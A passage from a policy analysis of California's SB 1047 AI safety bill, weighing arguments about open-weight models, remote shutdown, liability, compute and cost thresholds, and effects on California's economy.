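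Taken alone, the second item supports the lawyers' reading. But the bill's definition of a derivative included unmodified copies, so a downloaded copy belonged under the last item, and the rule applied to it only if the developer controlled it. The second item therefore meant the developer's original, which the developer normally controls. Under the lawyers' reading, a developer would also, oddly, have had to be able to switch off a stranger's unmodified copy, but not the same copy after the stranger had removed its safeguards.

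The lawyers knew the definition of a derivative, because earlier in the letter they quoted its next line, about copies modified in ways other than fine-tuning. A court would probably have rejected their reading, especially since staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had written that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". Still, a company about to spend $100 million might not want to rely on a court doing so.

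Two other complaints in the letter were weaker. The lawyers argued that every model would need a switch, because a developer cannot know before training whether its model will be covered. That was a good objection in April, when a model's performance could bring it under the bill. By August, coverage depended only on the amount of computing and its cost, and a developer has to budget for both. The lawyers also compared the switch to a backdoor in encryption that hackers could exploit. This assumes the switch would be inside the model, but the committee's staff had explained that developers could build it into the hardware used to train or run the model.

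The August amendments resolved this by adding "controlled by a developer" to the second item. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, says there was "no full shutdown requirement for open weight models outside the developer's control". The lawyers' letter and Li's warning about a kill switch both came before this change.

A limited kind of remote shutdown survived. The operator of a large computing cluster had to be able to shut down the machines of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, including machines that were only running models. The operator, though not the model's developer, could therefore have shut down the machines of a company that ran a downloaded model on that scale.

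### Weights the developer no longer holds

Fixing the shutdown rule did not help open developers with the duty of care over safeguards or the ban on risky releases. Both covered derivatives, even those the developer did not control. The final text excluded harms that had nothing to do with the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model, which implies that a developer could be responsible for a harm because it had released the weights.

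Ng would have had a stronger case for this point if he had quoted the bill's ban on release. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he instead quoted the duty to prevent unsafe modifications of a model and its derivatives, replacing the words "controlled by the developer" with an ellipsis. Those words limited the duty on derivatives to copies that the developer held.

Opponents rarely set out the whole argument, but put together it runs like this:

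1. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards.
2. The bill made the developer answer for what the model could do after such changes.
3. A developer cannot prevent the changes, or even see them, once it has published the weights.
4. The only safe course for the developer is therefore not to publish.

The AI Alliance wrote that liability for other people's uses would "make open sourcing models unviable" unless legislators limited the duties to cases where developers have control. The think-tank coalition, in its letter published by R Street Institute, conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

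The same coalition letter contains a reason to doubt that the bill would have phased out open models. One paragraph earlier, the signers complained that computing costs fall so fast that a competitor could train an equivalent model six months later and escape regulation. If so, an open developer could have matched a covered model, with no duties under the bill, once the training cost fell below $100 million. Open models would then have kept trailing the frontier, but they would not have disappeared.

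Meta had a stake in the question because it published the Llama models. Its letter of June 2024 is missing from the corpus, but journalists described it. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. According to the press newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), he argued that companies would be liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, and would be less willing to keep their technology open. Wiener answered that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", which was true, but Sherman's reported complaint was that the bill would discourage it.

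Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that Wiener gave the same assurance to a skeptical audience at Y Combinator, saying "I support open source". *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, by the bill's supporters, explained that the bill would let a developer publish any covered model after running safety tests and reaching a reasonable judgment about the results. Whether an open developer could ever reasonably reach that judgment remained in dispute.

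### Howard's example

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI lab Answer.AI and helped develop the fine-tuning method that language models now use, argued that it could not. His April submission to the bill's authors, Howard (2024), *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared models to word processors and web browsers. Howard (2024), *What policy makers need to know about AI*, made the technical case on 17 June.

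His example was Qwen 2, a Chinese open model that gave the Chinese government's view of political questions. It answered that Taiwan had never been a country and called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie. Other developers then fine-tuned it into a model called Dolphin, using about 0.03 percent of the original training time. Dolphin described Taiwan's status as disputed and reported that China had detained an estimated one million or more people.

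Under the rule Howard was discussing, the original developer stayed responsible until somebody had used 25 percent as much computing as the original training. Dolphin's makers had used roughly one eight-hundredth of that amount. Howard concluded that if a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, and anyone can change the model's behavior in a few hours, the developer can never release it. He proposed that legislators regulate "deployment", meaning running a system that uses a model, and not the release of weights.

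Howard's example shows that removing a developer's safeguards takes little extra training, which is the first step of the argument. But it does not show that so little training can make any model dangerous. Qwen 2's training data presumably included text about the camps, and the fine-tuning changed what the model would say. That amount of training would be much less likely to teach a model to design a pathogen if the model had learned almost nothing about pathogens.

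A developer can therefore remove the safeguards before publishing and test what the model can do without them. If the stripped model gives an attacker no serious help, the developer has good grounds for publishing. If it does give serious help, the bill would probably have kept the weights private, as its supporters intended. So the argument that developers could never publish fails for models that stay harmless when stripped. For the others, the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone should publish them.

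This reply has limits, because attackers may find better methods of fine-tuning after the release, or connect the model to tools that the developer never tried. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) raised this worry in a letter to Wiener of 8 August. They objected in particular to the duty to name tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives that other people had yet to create. Eleven days later, the amended bill instead required a testing procedure that took "reasonable care to evaluate" the risk from derivatives. A developer could follow such a procedure without predicting every modification.

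A larger problem with Howard's alternative, which Ng's proposal to regulate applications shares, is that an attacker who runs a downloaded model at home will ignore the rule. Howard admitted that another developer could always remove the safeguards from an open system, and that this kind of regulation only makes some conduct illegal.

He also thought that the bill, as written, covered almost nothing. It defined an "artificial intelligence model" as something whose outputs can influence its environment, and he argued that a base model does not fit because it only predicts missing words. Two days later, Howard (2024), *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, reported that the definition had been designed for AI systems, not models. The final text applied the definition to "artificial intelligence" in general and defined a covered model by its training. This removed most of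 the loophole, but the bill still regulated models, which was the opposite of what he wanted.

### Reasonable care without control

An open developer would have found it harder than a closed one to judge what counted as "reasonable care". A court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of "developers of comparably powerful models". Most of those kept their weights private, as Howard noted of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so their protocols could rely on monitoring users and blocking accounts. A judge might have excused an open developer from precautions it could not take, or might have decided that a careful company would have kept the ability to take them. The bill did not settle this, so developers would not have known the answer before the first lawsuit.

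The bill's definition of a safety protocol was also awkward, because the protocol had to state that compliance was required to "possess" the developer's covered model and derivatives. Read literally, this would have required everyone who downloaded a copy to follow the developer's protocol, which the developer would have had no means of enforcing. Legislators probably had the developer's own operations in mind, but the text did not limit the requirement to those.

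Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers complained, correctly, that the bill gave open models no specific protection. They also feared that courts might use guidelines from the bill's advisory committee on open-source AI against developers. This fear was overstated, because the committee's evaluation guidelines in the June text were for open models that "lack the ability to cause or enable critical harms". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had a more useful complaint about the same part of the bill, that its definition of open source left out the many models released with some legal or technical restrictions.

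### Marginal risk and the federal report

If a stripped model could help an attacker, the case for keeping it private depends on how much it adds to the help already available. Kapoor and colleagues examined this added risk, which is called marginal risk. Suppose an attacker with a search engine and the available closed models has a 2 percent chance of making a weapon, and a newly published model would raise the chance to 3 percent. The marginal risk is one percentage point. Opponents who used the concept argued that nobody had shown the marginal risk to be much above zero, and the review's findings largely supported that claim for 2024.

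SB 1047 took marginal risk into account, but more narrowly over time. The test in early June was whether a harm would have been much harder to cause without a covered model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that this might excuse a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee therefore limited the exclusion to information that people could get elsewhere.

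In the bill's final text, "elsewhere" meant sources other than a covered model or derivative. If a rival had already published an equally capable covered model, a developer could not have counted that model's answers as public information. This is stricter than the usual idea of marginal risk, which takes existing open models into account. The developer might have had another defense, because according to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway, and an equally capable rival model would be a strong reason to answer yes.

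Opponents could also cite the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which in July advised monitoring open models but not restricting them yet. In the letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren cited this advice, claimed that most of the discoveries behind current AI came from open source and open science, and warned that SB 1047 could badly damage American competitiveness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter and its own comments to the NTIA when it asked Newsom for a veto. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers supported their list of the benefits of open models by citing the firm's own NTIA submission, which is weak evidence because it shows only that the firm had taken the same position before.

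The NTIA's advice was a good argument against banning the open models of 2024, which SB 1047 did not do, but a weaker one against rules for models trained with about ten times as much computing as the most advanced models then. Monitoring can help a government stop the next release in time, but the government can't take back a model that has already been released. Monitoring also requires information, and the bill's published protocols and incident reports would have provided some of it. A legislator who agreed with the NTIA could consistently have supported those parts of the bill and opposed the ban on risky releases.

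### Academics on both sides

The University of California researchers' letter expressed concern for academic research, which relies on models that universities cannot afford to train. Howard had written in April that nearly all academic AI research, including safety research, was based on open source. To study why a model behaves as it does, researchers need to see its weights and internal calculations, but companies that sell access to closed models usually show only the answers.

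*Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* accepted much of this. Its signatories wrote that many of them worked with open and closed models every day, and that open models helped with certain kinds of research. But they added that researchers in other fields sometimes conclude that a project is too dangerous, and that an open release "can never be taken back". The published list has 81 names, about 30 of them from University of California campuses, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The university's researchers were divided, so neither letter represents academic AI researchers as a whole.

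Their main argument was that liability would stop a developer from releasing a model only if the developer itself thought the risk of catastrophe was too high. This leaves out the people who benefit from a release without paying for it. Suppose that publishing a model is worth $50 million to its developer and $2 billion to the universities and startups that use it for free, and that the expected harm is $100 million. Society gains from publication, but a developer that had to pay for all of the harm would expect to lose $50 million by publishing, so it would keep the weights private.

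The bill would have held developers liable only for harm that resulted from breaking its rules, so a careful company would usually have paid less than this. It would still have had to pay for audits, and it would have faced the risk that a court would disagree about what counted as careful. This is probably the best reason to think SB 1047 would have somewhat reduced open releases, even of models worth publishing.

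### Open models since the veto

The bill never took effect, so nobody can observe how many releases it would have prevented. The gap between open and closed models has changed considerably. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months on its own index of capabilities. The estimates used different methods, so they do not show exactly how much the gap had narrowed.

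Open models were still behind closed models in September 2026. SiliconANGLE (September 2026) reported in "Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family" that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark. Artificial Analysis (September 2026) gave Anthropic's closed model 58 in "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". This gap in points does not convert neatly into a lag in months.

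Howard had predicted that if California restricted open models, Americans would have to rely more on Chinese ones. The next two open models in Xiaomi's comparison, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are also Chinese. California never imposed the restriction, so SB 1047 did not cause Chinese developers' lead.

A short lag makes the risk of open models more pressing. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating one of its closed models as potentially able to help novices cause severe biological harm. If open models trail by less than a year, some may have reached a similar level during 2026, without the monitoring that OpenAI added. General benchmarks can't confirm this, because a model can match another on average and still be worse at biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, acknowledged that open models are valuable for research and for people with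 few resources. It also warned that their safeguards are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall them.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased what people could do in biology.

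OpenAI tested its own model with the methods of 2025, so a more skilled attacker might still succeed. But the test shows that an open developer could gather evidence about harmful modifications before releasing a model, which Howard had thought impossible. OpenAI used the results in deciding to release the model. If they had shown an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the model had been large enough to be covered, SB 1047 would have barred the release.

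## Were the compute and cost thresholds arbitrary?

SB 1047 would probably not have applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss, even though OpenAI tested it before release. OpenAI reported that training the larger version took about 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, which would have cost a few million dollars to rent. The bill applied to a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

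Opponents called these thresholds arbitrary for different reasons. Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill would soon cover many startups. Fei-Fei Li, and Governor Newsom in his veto message, thought it targeted the wrong models. These complaints conflict, because lowering the thresholds to catch small but dangerous models would have covered more startups, and raising them to spare startups would have missed more of those models.

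### Would the bill have spread?

In their letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold, up from none 16 months earlier. They cited an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, and concluded that the number of covered models would "likely at least triple within the year".

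The lawyers used the wrong threshold. Their figure of 3 × 10^25 operations applied only to someone who fine-tuned a model that was already covered. Their three examples, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4, were newly trained models, so the threshold for them was 10^26 operations, and none passed it. There were therefore probably no covered models in August 2024.

The lawyers' figures support a more careful argument. If every developer used 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, any model above about 2.4 × 10^25 operations would have a successor above 10^26 a year later. By those figures, about three models would be covered by the summer of 2025.

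Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so a successor would need about 2.6 times as many to reach the bill's 10^26 threshold. If training compute grows 4.1 times a year, that takes ln(2.63) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 0.69 years, or a little over eight months. Meta released the model in July 2024, so a successor on trend would have passed 10^26 in the spring of 2025.

To be covered, a model would also have had to cost more than $100 million to train. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours on H100 chips. At the same efficiency, 10^26 operations would take about 81 million hours, which would cost more than $100 million at an average cloud price above about $1.23 an hour. The table uses $2 an hour, a fairly low price for 2024.

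| Amount of training | Operations | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's threshold | 10^25 | 8 million | $16 million |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 | 24 million | $49 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 31 million | $62 million |
| SB 1047's threshold for new models | 10^26 | 81 million | $162 million |

The lawyers cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. They thought this made it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. But because of the cost condition, cheaper computing also takes models out of the bill. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $162 million run in the table would cost $81 million by 2026, and the bill would not apply to it. Brookings explains that legislators added the condition so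 that smaller companies could use large amounts of compute once it became cheap.

A leading company would still have been covered, because its compute would grow faster than prices fell. On these assumptions, Meta's successor model would have cost about $130 million in spring 2025, and spending on the largest training runs would have nearly tripled every year. The number of covered models would therefore have depended on how many companies were willing to spend $100 million on a single model. More companies were likely to do so, so the lawyers were right that the number of covered models would rise, but their argument did not show that the newly covered companies would be small.

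They also compared the thresholds to export controls from the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" to certain countries based on the machines' speed. Those limits would now apply to smartphones, since an iPhone 14 can perform 15.8 trillion operations a second. The comparison is a good warning about putting a fixed number into law, but the export rule had no cost threshold, and it measured a machine's speed, while SB 1047 measured the total computation used to train a model. An iPhone 14 running constantly would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

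### Which startups?

Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers also argued that the $100 million condition was "largely meaningless", because even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had higher training costs. They said many startups, including several the firm had funded, had raised well over $100 million to train models.

Money raised is poor evidence of what one model costs. A startup could raise $300 million, spend $100 million on staff and $100 million on running its product, and divide the rest among five models at $20 million each. The bill would cover none of them. The lawyers wrote in a footnote that well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on compute. That helps their case a little, but compute also goes into failed experiments and answering customers' questions. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Li's startup, World Labs, had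 raised $230 million. World Labs would have had to spend more than 40 percent of that on computing for one model before the bill applied.

Wiener overstated the opposing case when he wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". The bill had no exemption for new or small companies. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that training its Grok 3 model, released in February 2025, took several times 10^26 operations. The bill would presumably have covered xAI, which was less than two years old but had billions of dollars.

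The broadest claim from Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers was that the law would apply to anyone with access to a covered model who changed it "in any way". They were right that a modified copy counted as a covered model derivative and that the July text set no minimum compute or cost for derivatives. But the bill placed its safety duties on developers, and defined a developer as a person who performed the "initial training" of a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. If a startup had made a derivative by downloading a covered model and building a tutoring app on it, the safety duties would have fallen on the company that trained the original.

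The startup's lawyer might still have worried, because an earlier draft had been more explicit. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the 5 June text excluded "an application developer using sourced models" and end users from the definition of a developer. The committee removed the list because it created loopholes. Under the old wording, for example, OpenAI might have escaped the bill by buying the computing cluster it used to train its models. The new definition was better, but it no longer explicitly excluded people who built on other companies' models.

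Brookings also accuses Andreessen Horowitz of misconstruing the definition by claiming that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". This is unfair, because the July text had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning, and legislators added one of $10 million only in August. The omission made little difference at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost tens of millions of dollars in 2024.

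It could have mattered more from 2027, when a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the compute thresholds. The lawyers complained that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on this power, but the Division would have had to follow the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and target the models that posed the greatest risk. It also couldn't have changed the $100 million condition for new models.

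But no such condition limited the Division's power over fine-tuning. The committee's staff had already pointed to signs that a model's behavior begins to change after a tiny amount of additional training. If the Division had lowered the fine-tuning threshold to that amount, a startup that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a covered model could have become its developer, with all of a developer's duties. This was a better argument than any the lawyers made about thresholds, though they came close to making it. The August amendment addressed it by setting a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which Wiener presented as a response to the open-source community, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

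### Wiener's defense

Y Combinator had objected that a threshold of 10^26 operations might not reflect the abilities or risks of future models. It also claimed that the bill could apply to Google's search algorithm or a social network's recommendations. In his letter of 1 July, Wiener rejected the claim about ordinary software because such a program would have to pass both thresholds, but he wrote that he could understand the concern about future models.

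He argued that the threshold was a clear way to leave out models that, on the evidence at the time, could not cause a critical harm. He did not claim that every model above 10^26 operations was dangerous. Testers had examined the public models of the day for highly hazardous abilities, and none of those models had used 10^26 operations in training. The White House had chosen the same number for its executive order on AI, and the bill let California change its own threshold from 2027.

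This is a reasonable defense of a starting point. Any numerical limit is arbitrary at the edge, because a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is hardly different from one trained with 0.99 × 10^26. Developers can also estimate compute before training, which is useful because the bill required protections against theft from the start of training, when nobody can yet test the finished model's abilities.

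The defense gets weaker with time, however, because tests of 2024 models can't show what a developer will be able to do with the same amount of compute in 2028. The committee's staff thought it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations could one day cause a critical harm, but they also thought models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. They noted that the European Union had set its threshold at 10^25, so officials looking at much the same evidence had chosen thresholds that differed by a factor of ten.

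### The wrong models

Li called the threshold arbitrary and described it as covering models that use a certain amount of computing power "or" cost $100 million, but the bill required both. The bill would have covered a university, as she feared, only if the university spent over $100 million on the compute for one model, and being built at a university would not make such a model safer.

The bill may not have covered public universities. Its final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to a "person", which it defined with a list of private bodies ending in "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of California is a state institution, so a court might well have decided that it was not a person under the bill. Stanford, where Li works, is private and could not have made that argument.

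Newsom (2024) made the most consequential version of the objection when he vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that the bill covered models based on their cost and size without considering what they did. He accepted much of the case for regulation, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He also disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and allowed that California might have to act alone.

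In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom argued that smaller, specialized models could turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law aimed only at large models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

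The argument about small models has some force. The White House order that Wiener cited had a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, but SB 1047 did not. At the prices in the table, training a model of that size would cost about $160,000, and the bill excluded it because its minimum training cost was more than 600 times higher. A legislature worried about biological weapons had good reason to consider such models and could have added a separate rule for them. But their absence is a reason to extend the bill, and Newsom did not explain why it justified having no rule for large models in the meantime.

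The argument about basic functions is weaker. A covered model that summarizes emails may also be able to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, and the developer has to test the model whatever it is used for. The developer's main costs would have come from the model, and another harmless use would have added little. Judging a model by the setting where it is used also works poorly for the harms in the bill because, like Andrew Ng's proposal to regulate applications, it would miss attackers working in private.

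The "similar performance" clause in the early drafts, which the AI Alliance had criticized, was closer to what Newsom wanted. Deleting it made the bill more predictable for companies but less able to cover a small model with dangerous abilities.

Supporters of the bill replied that the choice of threshold depends on the harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, agreed with Newsom that this was the key question. He described the options as requiring developers to build the most capable future models safely, or letting them build such models unsafely and adding restrictions afterward. That is a little unfair to Newsom, who wrote that safety protocols and proactive guardrails were necessary. But Newsom did not say in his message which models the protocols should cover if size was not the test.

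### Training compute since the veto

Models began to pass 10^26 operations at about the time that Andreessen Horowitz's growth rate implied. Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in February 2025, probably exceeded it. Epoch AI projected that year that about ten models would be above 10^26 by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. Outsiders can't count the models or companies exactly, because the largest developers no longer publish how much compute they use.

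If the forecast is roughly right, the number of models above the compute threshold grew from none to about ten in two years, faster than the lawyers predicted. But Epoch AI counted only operations, and fewer models would also have met SB 1047's cost condition. The gap between the two counts would have grown as computing became cheaper. The developers known to have passed 10^26 operations by early 2025 were not the small companies the lawyers had described.

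Newsom's concern about small models has also gained some support. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open model that performed about as well as leading American models from earlier that year. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A model can therefore come close to the best available while falling far below both of the bill's thresholds. But the models V3 matched were also below the 10^26 compute threshold, so V3 doesn't show that a small model can be more dangerous than the largest ones of its time.

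GPT-5 is a harder case for the bill's approach. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came out six months later and was better at most tasks. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In post-training, the developer improves it further, often by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less compute because OpenAI had found that additional post-training improved its models more than the same amount of additional pretraining. OpenAI had not yet had time to do this on the scale of GPT-4.5, and competitors were pressing it to release a new model.

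OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a higher risk rating than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 took less compute to train. In February 2025 it rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for chemical, biological and similar weapons. In August it treated the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering as "High" in biology and chemistry. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI had revised its rating system in between and called the GPT-5 rating a precaution.

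Epoch AI's finding doesn't establish whether GPT-5 was below 10^26. If it was, SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to test GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, because the duties applied model by model. A company that already had a safety protocol for one model would probably have used it for the next, but the law would not have required it to.

The bill also did not specify whether post-training counted toward the operations used to train a model, an omission that matters more as developers shift toward post-training. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for post-training. If a court added them together, the model would be above the 10^26 threshold. If it treated the post-training as fine-tuning, the model would not be covered, because the fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. Adding them together is the more natural reading, since both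 stages change the model's weights, but a developer with $100 million at stake would have had a reason to argue otherwise.

The GPT-5 case shows that a fixed compute threshold can fail within a year of taking effect, well before California could have revised it in 2027. Compute may still be a useful guide. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more of it than GPT-4.5 had, because OpenAI would by then be able to do post-training on a larger scale. Legislators also kept a compute threshold in SB 53, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of that bill shows.

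The state agency could have lowered the 10^26 compute threshold, but as the legal blog Inside Global Tech noted, it could not have changed the $100 million condition. At $2 an hour, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $81 million, so the bill would not have covered it whatever compute threshold the agency chose. The cost condition would have protected startups from the outcome Andreessen Horowitz predicted, but it would also have kept the agency from fixing the problem Newsom described unless the legislature changed the law.

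## Would the bill have hurt California's economy, and was it a matter for Congress?

The $100 million condition kept nearly all startups outside the bill, but opponents still predicted that companies and engineers would leave California, investors would hold back, compliance would favor the largest firms, and China would catch up. Many also argued that Congress should make such rules, which was OpenAI's main objection.

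### Would companies have left?

In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the Chamber of Progress warned that tech companies would flee and take their tax revenue with them. To support a similar claim, lawyers for Andreessen Horowitz cited figures from CompTIA, a trade association, which ranked California ninth among the states by new tech businesses in 2023. San Francisco and San Jose had lost tech jobs since 2022. The lawyers also named companies that had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere, including Apple in North Carolina and Tesla in Texas.

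None of this evidence is about AI safety rules. Apple and Tesla announced those plans in 2021, and the job figures cover the whole tech industry during a period of heavy layoffs. The evidence shows that companies sometimes leave California, which Wiener had come close to denying when he wrote that "Miami and Austin are not a thing", but not that safety duties for a few very large developers would make any company leave.

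Wiener answered that people had made the same prediction about California's privacy law, and that it had "consistently proven false". He gave no figures, but some from his opponents support his point. NVCA wrote that more than 4,200 California AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, the year the privacy law took effect. NVCA meant to show how much the state could lose, but the figures also show that investors kept funding AI startups in California while that law was in force. The comparison has limits, because the privacy law never threatened to stop a company from releasing its main product.

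The other evidence, which three of the best-known letters relied on, was Meta's decision not to release an advanced version of Llama in the European Union. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers cited an article about it on 2 August. Lofgren cited the same article in the letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published on 7 August, as an example of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. OpenAI later quoted her warning.

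Meta's dispute with European regulators that summer was largely about training on Europeans' personal data, which SB 1047 did not regulate. The lawyers also used Apple as an example, but the article they cited concerned the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for dominant platforms. They wrote that Apple would not be making its AI models available, while the article's headline said only that Apple "may delay" some features.

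The European cases show that a large company may withhold a product when it dislikes or can't predict the rules. But neither company left Europe, so the cases support Lofgren's second prediction better than her first. Withholding a model would also have worked less well in California, because a developer based in San Francisco does business in the state even if it sells nothing there.

### Could a company have escaped by moving?

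Y Combinator had claimed that companies outside California would be "free from this burden as written", giving developers a strong reason to move. In his letter of 1 July, Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work". A company could avoid the bill only by not doing business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

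Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers answered that the text contained no such rule. They were right about the wording, since the bill's definitions of "developer" and "person" did not mention California. The privacy law expressly applies to companies that do business in the state, and the drafters could have copied that clause.

The lawyers then concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving, because courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. This is probably only partly right. A Texas company that offers its model to Californians is acting in California, and a court could apply the ban on risky releases to that offer without regulating anything in Texas. It is less clear that a court could apply the duties that began before training, because they would have concerned the company's work in Texas. Foley & Lardner similarly read the July text as covering companies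 that trained or provided covered models in California.

A developer that moved its training out of California might therefore have escaped some of the duties, but not the one it had most reason to fear. Wiener could have settled the question with a short amendment.

### Investment and the cost of complying

In late June, Andreessen Horowitz had predicted a "chilling effect" on investment without estimating its size. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicized a study by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave, and that uncertainty about liability would affect both startups and established companies. The uncertainty was real, especially for open developers, but it does not follow that much of the industry would have closed. Most AI companies would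 not have been developers under the bill. By NVCA's figures, the average California AI startup had raised less than $40 million since 2020, too little to train a covered model.

Investors in these smaller companies had a different worry, that a court could order a developer to shut down a covered model. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers pointed out that a business built on the model could then suddenly lose access to it. Under the final text, a court could have issued such an order before any harm occurred. Startups already run the risk that a supplier will withdraw a model, and the bill would have added to that risk.

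Nobody appears to have published a dollar estimate of the cost of complying with SB 1047. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, called the estimated cost "relatively low" in *Setting the Record Straight* but gave no number. The eight groups that signed the coalition letter published by R Street Institute called the costs "burdensome" and didn't give a number either.

A proposed federal rule gives a rough idea of what compliance might cost. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wanted developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, which officials estimated would take 333 hours in the first year. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thought such estimates were too low and asked three chatbots for their own, which came to 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but even 1,140 hours would cost about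 $340,000 at $300 an hour, or roughly a third of one percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

SB 1047 would have cost developers much more than a reporting rule, because it would also have required testing, security measures and annual audits. If a developer needed 20 specialists at $500,000 each and spent another $5 million on auditors and lawyers, for example, the total would be $15 million.

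| Compute cost of the model | Yearly cost of complying, as assumed | Share of compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $15 million | 15 percent |
| $300 million | $15 million | 5 percent |
| $1 billion | $15 million | 1.5 percent |

The lawyers' argument that compliance favors big companies holds up in this example, because a cost that doesn't grow with the model takes a larger share of a smaller developer's spending. But even the smallest developer here can spend $100 million on computing for a single model. Developers would also have spent some of the $15 million anyway, since the largest had already promised the White House to test their models.

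The eight groups objected to how the bill measured that $100 million. The bill used average market prices for cloud computing, while large customers negotiate their own prices, so the groups thought the average "difficult to impossible" to determine. The difficulty matters for a model that would cost $95 million by one estimate and $105 million by another. But developers would have made their own estimates, and most would have been far from the threshold.

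Supporters kept pointing out that only a few big companies would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo, both members of Congress, thought this was a danger, because those companies could then influence the regulators to protect their own position. This happens in other industries, but the argument fits the later versions of SB 1047 less well. The bill did not require a license, so regulators could not have kept a new competitor out. Large companies could still have lobbied over the regulations and audit rules.

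### The argument about China

According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz's campaign website against the bill claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". OpenAI wrote that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that the American lead was "by no means guaranteed".

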